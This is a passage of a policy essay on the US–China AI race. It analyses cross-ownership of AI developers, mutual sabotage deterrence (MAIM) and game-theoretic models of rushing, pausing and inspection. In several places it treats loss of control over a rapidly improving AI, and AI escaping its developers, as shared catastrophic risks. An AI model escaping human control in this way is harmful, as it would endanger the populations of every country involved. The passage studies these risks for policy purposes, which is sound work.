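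He also expects the American government to want full access to the most capable systems. He compares AGI companies with Lockheed Martin and other military contractors, which are privately owned but closely controlled by the Pentagon. For Beijing, buying into AGI Corp might feel much like buying into Lockheed Martin. The shares would be a good investment if American power grew, but they wouldn't protect China from that power.

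Bostrom mainly replies that the realistic alternatives are worse. If the United States ran a secret government project, or if a few private investors owned the leading company, China would have the same fears and no share of the profits. Joint ownership by governments wouldn't necessarily stop a rival project either. Intelsat, the satellite consortium, gave its member countries shares and votes, but the Soviet Union and its allies still built a competing network, Intersputnik.

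The comparison works if only the shares change, but in the single-company example, the United States and cooperating governments would also help AGI Corp gain "a big lead" by subsidizing it and restricting its competitors' access to chips. AGI Corp could also buy up its rivals. The plan would therefore make the company more threatening to China while offering China a stake in it. The version with several companies leaves out this help, so it would probably alarm China less, though each company might earn less for its shareholders.

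Bostrom allows that a rival might step back if the leader were so far ahead that competing would obviously be futile, or if there were overwhelming evidence that a race would probably end in catastrophe for everyone. He also says governments could add arms control agreements or non-aggression pacts to the model, which suggests he doesn't expect shares to provide security by themselves.

### Criticisms of open investment

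In *Open Global Investment*, Algon (2025) sorts the published criticisms into claims that the model won't work, that it won't do enough and that it will have bad side effects.

One reader of Bostrom's paper doubted that the model could work in China, where property rights are weaker and the Communist Party interferes more in companies. Bostrom replied that a Chinese version would, by definition, give foreign investors reasonably reliable protection. In his view, the objection makes a Chinese version less likely but no less desirable. The lower likelihood is still a serious problem for cross-ownership, because if Americans can't safely own much of China's developers, only China has money at risk, and the arrangement does little to stop the United States from sabotaging Chinese projects.

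Wei Dai, a computer scientist who had turned down an early chance to invest in Anthropic, objected that the model would reward founders and early investors for building something dangerous. Bostrom answered that these people had followed the existing rules, and that governments could still tax extreme gains more heavily. The rewards would go to people inside the leading country, so they wouldn't directly affect whether a rival holds back, but they could make the plan harder to defend to voters.

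Another comment in the same discussion pointed out that investors in an AI company lose money if they campaign for rules that would hurt it. This conflict of interest matters more when the investors are in a rival country. A Chinese official with a fortune in AGI Corp would have a reason to oppose sabotage, as Bostrom wants, but also to oppose an agreement to slow down. A stake might therefore prevent attacks on a project while weakening political support for making it safer.

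The votes may also give less control than they seem to. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that nobody has designed or tested corporate governance as a check on political power. Once a company had AGI, its chief executive might outwit the board and the largest shareholders, or ignore them. If American shareholders couldn't control the company, neither could a foreign government with 2 percent of the votes.

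Washington and Beijing might not agree to any of this. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) describes the two governments as already settled into not cooperating. Because of export controls, investment restrictions and China's countermeasures, any joint research would need approval at several levels and would predictably be refused. Buying shares requires less contact than joint research, but some of the same rules apply.

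Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a rival design intended to offer security as well as money. A group of countries would own the project, with the United States holding 52 percent of the votes. Countries outside the group could agree to stop training the most advanced AI. In return, they would receive cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, some equity, and a commitment from the members not to use AI to violate their sovereignty.

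The plan reserves 10 percent of the equity for all the countries that follow the rules, and divides half of that equally and half by population. If every country qualified, China would get about 0.9 percent, far below Bostrom's 20 percent, although it could also join and buy more. Most of the plan's appeal to China would therefore have to come from the promise about sovereignty. This at least addresses the right fear, but a project with superintelligent AI would have the power to break the promise, which is Powell's commitment problem again.

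### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues rely on force in their proposal, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name comes from mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering an attack. Under MAIM, if one state tries to dominate AI on its own, its rivals sabotage the attempt. They might first secretly degrade its training runs and, if that failed, damage its data centers.

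In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that a state that alone controlled superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task, could invent new weapons faster than anyone else and might even escape nuclear deterrence. Its rivals couldn't rely on its promises. Hendrycks and Khoja say an American promise of peaceful use wouldn't reassure Russia, for example. Rivals would therefore see the project as a threat to their existence and try to stop it before it succeeded.

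They think sabotage would be feasible because AI projects are hard to protect. The data centers are too big and too hot to move underground easily, security at most developers is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The most important warning sign would be what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors without human help. They expect such a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would give rivals time to act.

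Unlike retaliation in nuclear deterrence, sabotage under MAIM comes before the harm. The saboteur is preventing an attack it fears, so the threat can work even if the victim never learns who sabotaged it. Hendrycks and Khoja regard this kind of sabotage as likely whether or not anyone adopts their proposals. They recommend making it more orderly, with agreed warning signs, gradual escalation and inspections, so that a government doesn't panic and start with missiles.

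The premise applies to both sides. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by the same writers as the original proposal, describes a scenario in which China reaches the brink of superintelligence first. According to the article, the United States might then rationally threaten cyberattacks on Chinese data centers.

### The relative-gains objection at its strongest

Most of the states in Grieco's examples only turned down an unequal deal or asked for better terms. The states in MAIM would risk a war to destroy a project that might have made them richer. If great powers behave this way, country B will sabotage country A's project no matter how much of it B owns.

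Even an equal split of the profits, which a state would always accept under Grieco's formula, wouldn't satisfy a government that won't tolerate a large disadvantage in AI itself.

Hendrycks and Khoja base this behavior on fear for survival, so the states they describe needn't dislike a rival's success for its own sake. That puts them closer to Powell, who describes states that care about the gap because they expect to suffer for it later. The premise therefore depends on the claim that an AI lead would let its owner dominate everyone else, which many people dispute.

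They also give a reason for sabotage unrelated to position. If A loses control of its AI, B may be destroyed along with A. B might sabotage A's project for this reason even if B cared only about absolute gains and A were a friend. Shares in A's AI wouldn't do much to reduce this fear, but evidence that the project was safe would.

History only partly supports the premise. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program, which show that a government will attack a project it considers dangerous. But Iran is much weaker than the United States. When the United States was building the first atomic bomb, the Soviet Union spied on the project and hurried to build its own, and the United States did not bomb Soviet laboratories to stop it. Great powers seem to prefer catching up with a strong rival over attacking it, at least when they think they can.

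Critics of MAIM also doubt that threatening sabotage would work. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a researcher at RAND, the American policy research organization, argues that the threat isn't credible because neither country could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. David Abecassis argues that even a credible threat might fail to deter, because a government that goes ahead and is attacked loses little more than it would have lost by giving up its project, so it might as well try.

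Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined government would have to spend money defending its data centers, which would slow it down. They add that a government that refused all talks and inspections would confirm its bad intentions, and its rivals could then consider stronger measures.

If the critics are right, B may decide that sabotage is too difficult and build its own AI as fast as it can. Cross-ownership would then be less useful, because shares discourage sabotage more than they discourage racing.

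### Can the two proposals work together?

A successful stake would partly undermine MAIM. Suppose B, with its trillion-dollar stake, threatens to attack A's developer if the developer starts an intelligence recursion. The attack would cost B a lot of money, so A may conclude that B is bluffing. The shares would make sabotage less likely, as Bostrom hopes, but they would also make it safer for A to rush to superintelligence.

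A stake would restrain B less if B feared domination than if it feared only commercial defeat. It would therefore discourage the attacks B had the least reason to make, which is fairly attractive. The danger is that A might misjudge how frightened B is.

Bostrom's kill switches combine elements of both proposals. They would let foreign countries stop the American data centers without hacking or bombing them. He intends them to protect investors, but a group of countries could also use them if it feared how the United States would use its AI. A switch that China could operate alone would reassure China much more than one that required five other countries to agree, though for the same reason the United States would be much less likely to allow it.

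### Root's model of mutual sabotage

The RAND paper *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race as a game between the United States and China. In the first version, a prisoner's dilemma, each country chooses once whether to cooperate or sabotage the other. Economic growth is highest if both cooperate, but each country does better by sabotaging, regardless of the other's choice, so both sabotage.

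As an invented example, suppose each country gains 5 if both cooperate and 2 if both sabotage. A country that sabotages alone gains 6 and leaves the other with 1. Cooperation produces the largest total, 10, but each country can improve its own result by sabotaging the other.

If all these gains are money, cross-ownership can solve the problem. Suppose each country receives 30 percent of the other's gains and keeps 70 percent of its own. A lone saboteur now gets 4.5, less than the 5 it would get by cooperating. A country that cooperates while the other attacks gets 2.5, more than the 2 it would get by attacking too. Each country therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

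Now suppose that half of the lone saboteur's 6 is military security, which it can't share. With the same shareholdings it gets 5.4, so attacking is again better than cooperating. Its victim gets only 1.6 and would have done better to attack too, so both countries go back to sabotage.

Root then adds complications, and the first three make the rivalry worse. One is "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs, which would presumably increase the part of the prize that shareholders can't divide. Another is the possibility of striking first, which gives each country a reason to act before the other does.

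The third is repeated play, which is more surprising because repetition usually helps players cooperate. One plausible explanation is that if a country gains a big enough lead in an early round, its rival may be unable to punish it for cheating.

The result improves when Root includes dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse of AI, loss of control over it, and its spread to other actors. These could create the conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous AI from spreading. The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated in a similar way when both signed the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons while continuing to arm against each other. Neither had to accept the other's lead, so concern about relative gains was less of an obstacle.

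### When shared danger helps

Bostrom suggests that extreme danger could persuade a rival to step back, but that rival would have to let the other country win. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives a reason to doubt that China would. It argues that an American superintelligence that escaped control would be no better for China than one that gave the United States a decisive advantage. In the Oxford race model, a country that considers its rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster has an enmity of 1.

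At that level, danger alone doesn't give China a reason to leave the race. Its payoff from leaving is zero whether the American project succeeds or fails, while staying in gives it some chance of winning safely, even if the race is extremely dangerous.

Suppose that shares and other assurances lowered China's enmity to 0.5, and that an American project with no competitor would be 90 percent safe. Stepping back would then be worth 0.45 to China. If China had an even chance of winning a race, and the winner's AI would be 80 percent safe, racing would be worth 0.6, so China would race. If the race cut safety to 20 percent, racing would be worth only 0.15, and China would do better to step back. A stake can therefore be much more persuasive when a race would be dangerous for both sides, but only if the stake and other assurances have first made losing bearable.

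## How large a stake would have to be

The size of the stake needed depends on what its holder would do without it. Two rivals that might rush out unsafe AI may each need almost half of the other's profits to slow down. A smaller stake could prevent sabotage if the rivals are competing mainly for money. If they are competing for military and political power, even owning the whole rival company might not be enough.

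### The prize at which countries rush

The finance scholar David Tan models the rush in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Two countries can each release AGI, and each decides whether to go first. The winner pays I to deploy its AI, which earns a money prize, M. The loser receives a share of it, S, and the winner keeps the rest. The AI is safe with probability π, and if it isn't, a disaster follows in which each country loses D.

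The country that goes first can expect

(1 − S)πM − (1 − π)D − I

and the other can expect

SπM − (1 − π)D.

A country rushes if it expects more from going first. The expected loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both cases, so it drops out of the comparison. Countries then rush whenever the prize is larger than

M* = I/((1 − 2S)π).

Suppose deployment costs 1 and the AI has an even chance of being safe.

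| Loser's share (S) | Prize above which countries rush (M*) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.3 |
| 25% | 4 |
| 40% | 10 |
| 50% | No prize is large enough |

A 20 percent stake, the most Bostrom suggests for any one country, makes little difference here. The prize in a real AI race would presumably be many times the cost of deployment. If it were 100 times the cost, each country would need 49 percent of the other's profits before it stopped rushing.

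The formula also assumes that the loser gets its share whichever country loses. If B owns part of A's developer but A owns nothing in B's, the 2 disappears from the formula, and a 50 percent stake raises M* only to 4. Stakes of 25 percent in both directions would also raise it to 4. If Americans can't safely own much of China's developers, a Chinese stake in an American one would have to be about twice as large as each of two mutual stakes to have the same effect.

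As an example of how the disaster drops out, suppose the prize is 10, each country would lose 20 in a disaster, and there are no shares. The country that goes first can expect to lose 6, and the one that waits can expect to lose 10. Both would be better off if nobody deployed, but each would rather go first than second. Tan calls the range of prizes where this happens the "suicide region". Here it runs from 2 to 22. If each country would lose 100 in a disaster, it runs from 2 to 102, so a worse disaster makes racing irrational for a wider range of prizes but doesn't stop the countries from racing.

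Shares would have to reach 48 percent to close the region if the disaster means a loss of 20, and 49.5 percent if it means a loss of 100. With shares that large, countries would deploy only for a prize that justified the risk to both of them.

### Power that shareholders can't divide

Tan expects the loser's share to be close to zero without an agreement, because the winner would dominate the loser militarily and politically as well as economically. He recommends a windfall clause to raise that share, but the clause would divide only money.

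Non-transferable power, P, can represent the rest. It is the value of the military and political advantage that stays with the winner however the countries divide the profits. Tan's model has no such term, so what follows is an illustrative extension of it. The country that goes first now expects an additional πP. At a stake of 50 percent, the money no longer gives either country a reason to rush, but each still prefers to go first whenever

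πP > I.

With the numbers used above, this happens when P is greater than 2. If the money prize is 10 and P is 4, the stake needed to stop the rush rises to 60 percent. If P is 12, each country would need to own all of the other's developer, and if P is higher than 12, no stake works.

Stakes above 50 percent would also be strange in practice, because each country would receive more money if its rival won, and foreigners would own most of the company its security depended on. Governments that won't sell each other their best chips seem very unlikely to agree to this.

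### Enough to prevent sabotage

In Tan's model, B can't stop A from deploying. If B can sabotage A's developer, the calculation changes, because B can make sure that neither country gets anything.

Grieco's formula, in which a state's utility is its own payoff minus k times the amount by which its rival's payoff exceeds it, gives one way to estimate the stake that would restrain B. If B holds back, it receives SM, while A keeps (1 − S)M and also gets P. If B sabotages the project, both payoffs are zero and B's utility falls by c, the total cost of sabotage, which includes the operation itself, any retaliation and the risk of war. B holds back if

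S ≥ [k(M + P) − c]/[(1 + 2k)M].

The table shows the stake B would need if the money prize is 100 and c is 10. These numbers are also only illustrative.

| Sensitivity to gaps (k) | P = 0 | P = 50 | P = 100 | P = 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 33% | 45% | 83% |
| 1 | 30% | 47% | 63% | 113% |
| 2 | 38% | 58% | 78% | 138% |

If the prize is all money, B never needs a stake of more than half, however much it dislikes gaps. But once P is as large as M, B needs nearly the whole company if it is extremely sensitive to gaps.

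The table favors a modest stake more than Tan's formula does, because sabotage leaves B with nothing. A country that rushes, by contrast, hopes to win the prize, so its rival has to offer it much more to wait.

Making sabotage harder, perhaps through better security at A's data centers, would reduce the stake B needs. If an attack has only a one-in-four chance of working and B keeps its shares when it fails, a cost of 10 discourages B as much as a cost of 40 would if success were certain. When k is 1, the required stake falls from 30 to 20 percent with no P, and from 47 to 37 percent with a P of 50.

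Nobody has measured k for China or the United States, and P is even harder to estimate, so a negotiator can't use the table to choose between offering 30 percent and 40. The table does suggest that the negotiator should worry about P first, since the required stake changes more from left to right than from top to bottom.

### Shares that the winner might cancel

So far, we have assumed B is certain that A will pay. If B thinks the probability that A will honor the shares is only q, a stake of S restrains B only as much as a guaranteed stake of qS. With k at 1 and no P, B needs 30 percent if payment is certain and 60 percent if q is one half. If q is below 0.3, even a 100 percent stake isn't enough.

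B would probably expect q to be lower when A's advantage is greater. Suppose B puts q at 0.9 when P is 0 and at 0.6 when P is 50. It would then need stakes of 33 and 78 percent, instead of 30 and 47. A greater advantage raises the required stake both because B needs more money to tolerate A's lead and because B is less likely to receive it.

Offering B a larger stake may not help, since A would save more by canceling it. Suppose q falls by one percentage point for every point of the stake. A 20 percent stake is then worth 16 percent to B, a 50 percent stake is worth 25, and an 80 percent stake is worth 16. B can never get the equivalent of a guaranteed 30 percent, so it would attack even if the prize were all money.

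A low q represents the commitment problem, since B may have no way to punish A for keeping everything once A has won. Even an ordinary company that owed sums this large might find it cheaper to break the contract and pay the damages a court awarded.

Patell and Guest point out that A's intentions could change along with its power. Other leaders may be in office by the time the AI succeeds, and even the same leaders may want different things once they could dominate everyone. A also can't prove its good faith with an expensive gesture today, because a government that planned to exploit its victory would gain more from avoiding sabotage than an honest one would, so it would be at least as willing to pay for the gesture.

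A could instead deposit assets with a third party and forfeit them if it broke its promise to pay dividends. Patell and Guest discuss such deposits as security for a different promise, not to threaten other countries' survival. If A has deposited 50 and canceling B's shares would save it 30, A would lose more by canceling than by continuing to pay. But if AI then makes the profits ten times as large, canceling would save A 300, and the deposit would be too small to deter it.

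Patell and Guest suggest a deposit that grows with the economy, or one made up of things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artifacts. Their most practical suggestion is to house many of A's AI chips in a country that A doesn't control. A could still use the chips remotely, but the host country could seize or destroy them if A broke the agreement.

If A were powerful enough, it might try to take its deposit back by force. The country holding the deposit would have to be ready to destroy it as soon as A attacked B, so that A would need to attack both countries at once. That would be harder than attacking B alone, but perhaps not hard enough to stop a country with a decisive strategic advantage.

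If B expects to catch up within, say, five years, A's promise and deposit may have to last only that long. This is probably the best case for relying on a deposit, because a temporary lead also gives A less power to ignore its obligations.

Tan proposes a deposit for a different purpose. A country would lose it for releasing AI without an independent safety certificate, and he models this as an extra loss when the AI fails. In the earlier example, the prize at which countries rush is 2. A deposit of 10 raises that threshold to 12, and a 20 percent stake raises it only to 3.3, but the two together raise it to 20. To remove the suicide region by itself, the deposit would have to be twice each country's loss from the disaster, which Tan admits nobody could afford if the disaster were global ruin. A smaller deposit could still make a modest stake much more useful.

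### Putting a price on survival

The figures for P hold only if a government would accept some amount of money for a loss of power, and it might not. In an article for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, Tan argues that states will race even when catastrophe is likely, because they consider certain defeat and the loss of sovereignty worse. If governments think this way, no stake would be large enough to offset their fear of losing.

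But A's lead might not make B's defeat certain. People take dangerous jobs for higher pay, although few would sell their lives. Governments also accept small risks to their survival, by trading with countries that might one day attack them and by spending only part of their income on defense. Even if a government wouldn't sell its independence at any price, it might accept money for a slightly higher chance of losing it.

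Suppose B cares only about its own results, as states do in Powell's model, and values its independence at 1,000. The money prize is 100, and sabotage costs 10. If B thinks A's success would create a 3 percent chance of domination, it expects to lose 30 by holding back. A guaranteed 20 percent stake, worth 20, is then enough, because it reduces the expected loss to 10, which equals the cost of sabotage.

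If the chance of domination is 5 percent, B needs a 40 percent stake, and above 11 percent it needs more than the whole company. Each extra percentage point of risk adds ten points to the stake, and no intelligence service could estimate the risk that precisely. A government that first put the risk at 3 percent could read one alarming report and decide that its shares were worth far too little.

This makes a stake fragile even for a government willing to accept some risk to its survival in exchange for money. It also means reassurance could be worth a lot of money. If A could persuade B that the chance of domination was 3 percent instead of 8, B would need 20 percent of the developer instead of 70.

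### How large a disaster makes a pause worthwhile

A smaller stake might be enough if the rivals were deciding whether to pause. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that can either race toward superintelligence or stop and make it safe. Winning without a disaster is worth 1 to a country, and a disaster costs it C. Losing without a disaster is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so losing is worth nothing if W is 1.

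They assume that a country that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster, based on surveys of AI researchers. They also assume that a country that pauses and still wins causes no disaster. In one of their main examples, two equally capable countries each have an even chance of winning if they make the same choice. If one races while the other pauses, the racer's chance is 82 percent under their formula.

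Suppose C is 1 and B expects A to pause. If W is 1, pausing is worth 0.5 to B and racing is worth 0.57, so B races. If W is 0.7, pausing is worth 0.65 and racing is worth 0.63, so B pauses too. B would still rather win than lose, but the smaller advantage no longer justifies the risk of racing.

By their formulas, both countries can settle on a pause if C is at least 1.6 when W is 1, or at least 0.8 when W is 0.7. At these levels, each country pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same. For a country to pause even while its rival races, C has to be at least 8.9 when W is 1, or at least 5.9 when W is 0.7.

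The weaker country, B, is harder to persuade. If A would win 73 percent of the time when both made the same choice, A is willing to pause alongside B at a C of only 0.4, but B needs a C of 2.8 to pause alongside A because racing is its best chance of overtaking. Lowering B's W to 0.7 reduces the C it needs to 1.65.

Roussel and colleagues don't consider shareholdings, but their formula can be used to estimate how shares might change the result. Suppose victory is worth 100 to each country, 60 in money and 40 in power, and the two are equally capable. Without shares, the loss from a disaster has to be at least 159 before both will pause. This threshold falls to 109 if each country owns 20 percent of the other's developer, and to 34 if each owns half. Even if 80 of the 100 is power, owning half of each other's developer lowers the threshold to 117.

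This result is much better for cross-ownership than the one in the sabotage table. The stake only has to make a dangerous gamble less attractive to B than a safe contest. It doesn't have to compensate B for A's victory, because B is also giving up the danger of the gamble.

However, the model assumes a favorable kind of pause, in which both countries stop, the danger disappears, and one of them still wins the prize safely. A real pause might last for decades, greatly reduce economic growth, and end without making superintelligence safe. Each government would also have to check that its rival had stopped.

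Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost of disaster is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. Their evidence shows that more people are worried, but not that governments consider a disaster 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in September 2026 by calling for AI development to slow so that safety work could catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. But none of them speaks for a government, and it is mainly governments that fear domination.

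### Why the models disagree about catastrophe

In Tan's model, the size of the disaster has no effect on whether countries rush, while in the model of Roussel and colleagues, a large enough disaster makes them pause. The results differ because Tan assumes that if one country holds back, its rival will deploy anyway, so the danger is the same whoever goes first. Roussel and colleagues let both countries stop, which removes the danger.

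In the example with a prize of 10, a country loses 6 if it goes first and 10 if it goes second. If neither deploys, neither loses anything. A country should therefore wait if it trusts its rival to wait. Otherwise it should rush, and making the disaster worse wouldn't change that.

Tan makes a similar point about nuclear weapons. A country that does not launch a first strike can expect to survive if its enemy also holds back, so a first strike becomes less attractive as war becomes more destructive. He thinks cooperation may be possible before an AI race begins, but he sees the current race as already underway. That may be too pessimistic, because competitors can still slow down after a race has begun if they can see each other doing so.

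*Cooperating against Catastrophe* analyzes a race in which two firms watch each other's progress and can change speed at any time. Disaster is possible only while their AI is ahead of safety research. With one set of the paper's example values, the firms can't sustain a safe pace from an even start if the effective rate of disaster is below 0.5. Between 0.5 and 1, both racing and keeping to a safe pace are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Above 1, permanent racing is no longer stable.

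Hiding progress makes a safe pace harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival finds out. Regular reports to shareholders could help. But Tan warns that openness may backfire near the end of a race, when a country that sees its rival about to deploy might release its own unsafe AI first. He therefore recommends combining monitoring with a shared prize.

Tan and Roussel et al. also predict different outcomes after a smaller AI disaster that frightened everyone without ruining them. Tan expects the race to continue unless governments respond by changing who pays for failures or who shares the profits. In Roussel et al.'s model, the fright would raise C and could be enough to produce a pause.

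If A's AI is dangerous, B has another reason to sabotage it. Suppose the AI has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that would cost each country 200, and sabotage would prevent that disaster. With k at 1, a money prize of 100, no P and a sabotage cost of 10, the stake needed to keep B from attacking rises from 30 to 37 percent. A shared danger could therefore make it harder to persuade B to tolerate A's project in return for a stake, even though it could also make a joint pause easier to agree on.

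A country may also rush because it trusts its own engineers more than its rival's. Suppose B thinks its AI would be safe with probability 0.5 and A's with probability 0.4. The prize is 10, deployment costs 1, each country would lose 20 in a disaster, and each owns half of the other's developer. B still expects to be 1.5 better off going first than letting A go first, because it thinks A's AI is more likely to cause a disaster. If A thinks the same about B, even an equal split won't stop them from rushing. Letting each country inspect the other's safety work might help more than a larger stake.

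### A broker instead of an enforcer

Tan's deposits and prize-sharing agreements need somebody who can make the winner pay. Eduard Kapelko tries to avoid that need in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, which builds on Tan's model. He proposes a broker, which AI laboratories would use voluntarily, to arrange the sharing of computing power, data and research. The broker would charge a Pigouvian tax, a fee equal to the harm a deal does to others, which here is the extra risk from speeding up the race. The fees would fund AI safety research.

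Suppose a deal would create 20 in new value for two laboratories. If they negotiate it themselves, finding suitable assets to share and checking that neither cheats costs them 15, so each gains 2.5. If a broker charges 6 to do this work, each gains 7. Two laboratories that met through the broker might later make a deal secretly, saving 3 each. If the broker found out, it would exclude them from future deals worth 7 each, so they have a reason to keep paying even though nobody can force them to.

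The laboratories share the gains from working together, but the loser gets none of the winner's prize. Kapelko relies on the research fund to make AI safer, which lowers the expected loss from disaster and eventually closes the suicide region.

He argues that going first would then lose its strategic advantage, but the formula for M* doesn't support this. With no shares, the prize at which countries rush falls from 2 to 1 when the chance of safe AI rises from 50 to 100 percent. The AI they rushed out would work as intended, which would be a huge improvement, but the loser could still end up at the winner's mercy.

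Kapelko's proof also requires the loser to receive some share of the prize. If a disaster would cost each country 20 and deployment costs 1, a loser's share of 10 percent means the region closes when AI is 99.4 percent likely to be safe. With a share of 40 percent, the region closes when AI is 90 percent likely to be safe. A stake could therefore reduce how much safety research has to achieve.

The research could also make matters worse, because some work on AI safety makes AI more capable. Kapelko shows that if too much of the money goes to such work, arranging more deals won't make the plan work. He wants the broker to fund only projects that pass a test for this effect, though he concedes the tests are imperfect.

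Kapelko thinks the broker would mostly serve companies whose governments allow them to cooperate. That could slow a race among American laboratories, but it would give Beijing no stake in their success. The broker's only punishment is exclusion from future deals, and a winner with a decisive lead might not need those deals.

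## Would an AI lead be decisive, and can anything besides money close the gap?

The stake country B needs depends mostly on what country A could do with its lead, and people disagree about whether A could use it to dominate everyone else. American officials seem to take the idea of a decisive lead more seriously than Chinese officials do. Two recent proposals go beyond dividends. Under one, the two countries would share the AI itself, and under the other, each would check that its rival wasn't pulling ahead.

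### Why a lead might be decisive

In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum dispute the argument that an AI lead would be decisive. According to that argument, large groups of AGI systems could do most kinds of work, including research. The country that controlled them would grow richer and invent things faster than its rivals, and could turn both advantages into military strength.

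Even a small lead might be decisive if progress sped up sharply. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, by the same two philosophers and Matthew Rendall, quotes William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse's prediction that AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in a decade unless countries agree to slow down. At that rate, a six-month lead would equal five years of ordinary progress.

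A five-year lead wouldn't normally let one nuclear power dominate another, so the argument seems to depend on either much faster progress or a discovery that works specifically against nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues mention AI that could find submarines and mobile missile launchers, or run an impenetrable missile defense. They also cite political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures could thwart these methods and that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome them.

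Simple arithmetic supports Fearon. If B has 300 warheads and A can destroy 99 percent of them, three still get through, and A would have to trust a system that nobody had tested in a war. But this kind of reasoning may be of little use against something far cleverer than the people doing it. Rendall and colleagues compare it to gorillas pondering how humans might defeat them. They add that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make a government quick to launch its weapons in a crisis.

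### Whether a rival could keep up

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that any single step in AI would be decisive. If AI developed through 30 levels, a country at level 30 might easily dominate one at level 15 but be unable to dominate one at level 29. They also cite the view that military strength depends on having many weapons such as drones, which a country must still manufacture, and robotics has progressed slowly.

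B could also avoid falling 15 levels behind by stealing A's models. AI companies are generally thought to rate two or three on a five-point security scale, where a five means being able to keep out a determined major government. But B would still need chips to run a stolen model, and the model would only be as good as A's AI on the day of the theft. In a very fast intelligence explosion, B might have to steal again every few weeks.

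Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that A couldn't get far ahead because B could sabotage it. A stake in A would weaken this argument by discouraging B from attacking.

They also point out that a country has a decisive advantage only if it still controls its AI, and an explosion rapid enough to open a large lead is also the kind most likely to escape control. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue similarly in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would be militarily decisive and states put survival first, a race to build it would greatly increase the risk of war and of losing control. This gives A a good reason not to rush but does little to reassure B, which could be ruined either way.

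Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum express their doubts with a simple game. In the version they attribute to supporters of racing, each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They cut the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because victory may not bring dominance, and the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because racing is dangerous. With these payoffs, a country that expects its rival to hold back gains nothing by racing.

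If these payoffs were money, the change would greatly reduce the stake needed. In the original game, holding back would be better than racing alone only if a lone racer had to give its rival more than 25 percent of its winnings. In the revised game, any stake would be enough, since even a 10 percent stake leaves a lone racer with 2.7. In both games, though, a country that expected its rival to race would still race too, unless the stake were larger. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on the exact numbers, but on their argument, doubting that a lead would be decisive seems to be a reason to support cross-ownership.

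### Ahead in models, behind in machines

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, makes a different objection in *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026). He argues that the race has no single finish line because countries compete separately over the best models, computing power, technical standards and the use of AI in robots, factories and weapons. A lead in one area doesn't automatically carry over to the others. Kahl thinks the most plausible result is "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", in which the United States and China each lead in some areas.

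According to Kahl, American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI computing power and Chinese companies about 10 percent. American models are also better, but for many everyday uses the difference was already marginal in January 2026. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, calls himself "a skeptic only of the decisive strategic advantage". He thinks the United States needs more electricity and manufacturing, and that China might do better once computing power is no longer the main bottleneck.

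Bipolarity would suit cross-ownership. If A had the best models and B had the best robots, each would have something worth owning, and holdings in both directions could be roughly equal. Neither country could easily dominate the other, so each would have less fear for dividends to offset.

Kahl's argument is more convincing about the AI of early 2026 than about superintelligence, which could presumably design better robots and factories for whichever country had it. That country would still have to build them, and B might catch up in the meantime. Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that people disagree about whether superintelligence is coming and whether rivals could quickly imitate a breakthrough. The answers to both questions affect how long A would stay ahead, which is easier to reason about than whether A would "win".

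### How long a lead has to be

The economist Li Gan (2026) treats this as a question of timing. *Agreements Have a Clock* models two countries that agree to pause the development of more capable AI while continuing safety research. Either could cheat by advancing in secret. Cheating is dangerous if the cheater can reach a decisive position before the other country finds out and restarts its own program. The response window is the time the cheater has to do this.

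In the main example, A starts six months ahead, and 81 percent of B's progress comes from ideas that spread from A. If A stops while B continues, B has less to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six.

The window shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so a secret project moves faster the later it starts. B could catch up in 8.6 months after a one-year pause, and in 5.7 months after a two-year pause, even though the visible gap between the two countries' AI hasn't changed.

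Inspections can deter cheating, but they cost money. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it succeeds and 1 if it is caught in time, so cheating isn't worthwhile if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32 percent. As the window shrinks, each country has to inspect more often to keep the chance that high, and neither will spend more than the 1.5 it gains by not racing. At the assumed cost of inspections, the agreement stops being worthwhile when the window falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 19.

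Halving the cost of inspections would keep the agreement going until month 32 of a planned 36-month pause. Doubling the cost would prevent any agreement. If both countries also did the same verified safety research, the agreement would be worth more to each and could last until month 25 or 26.

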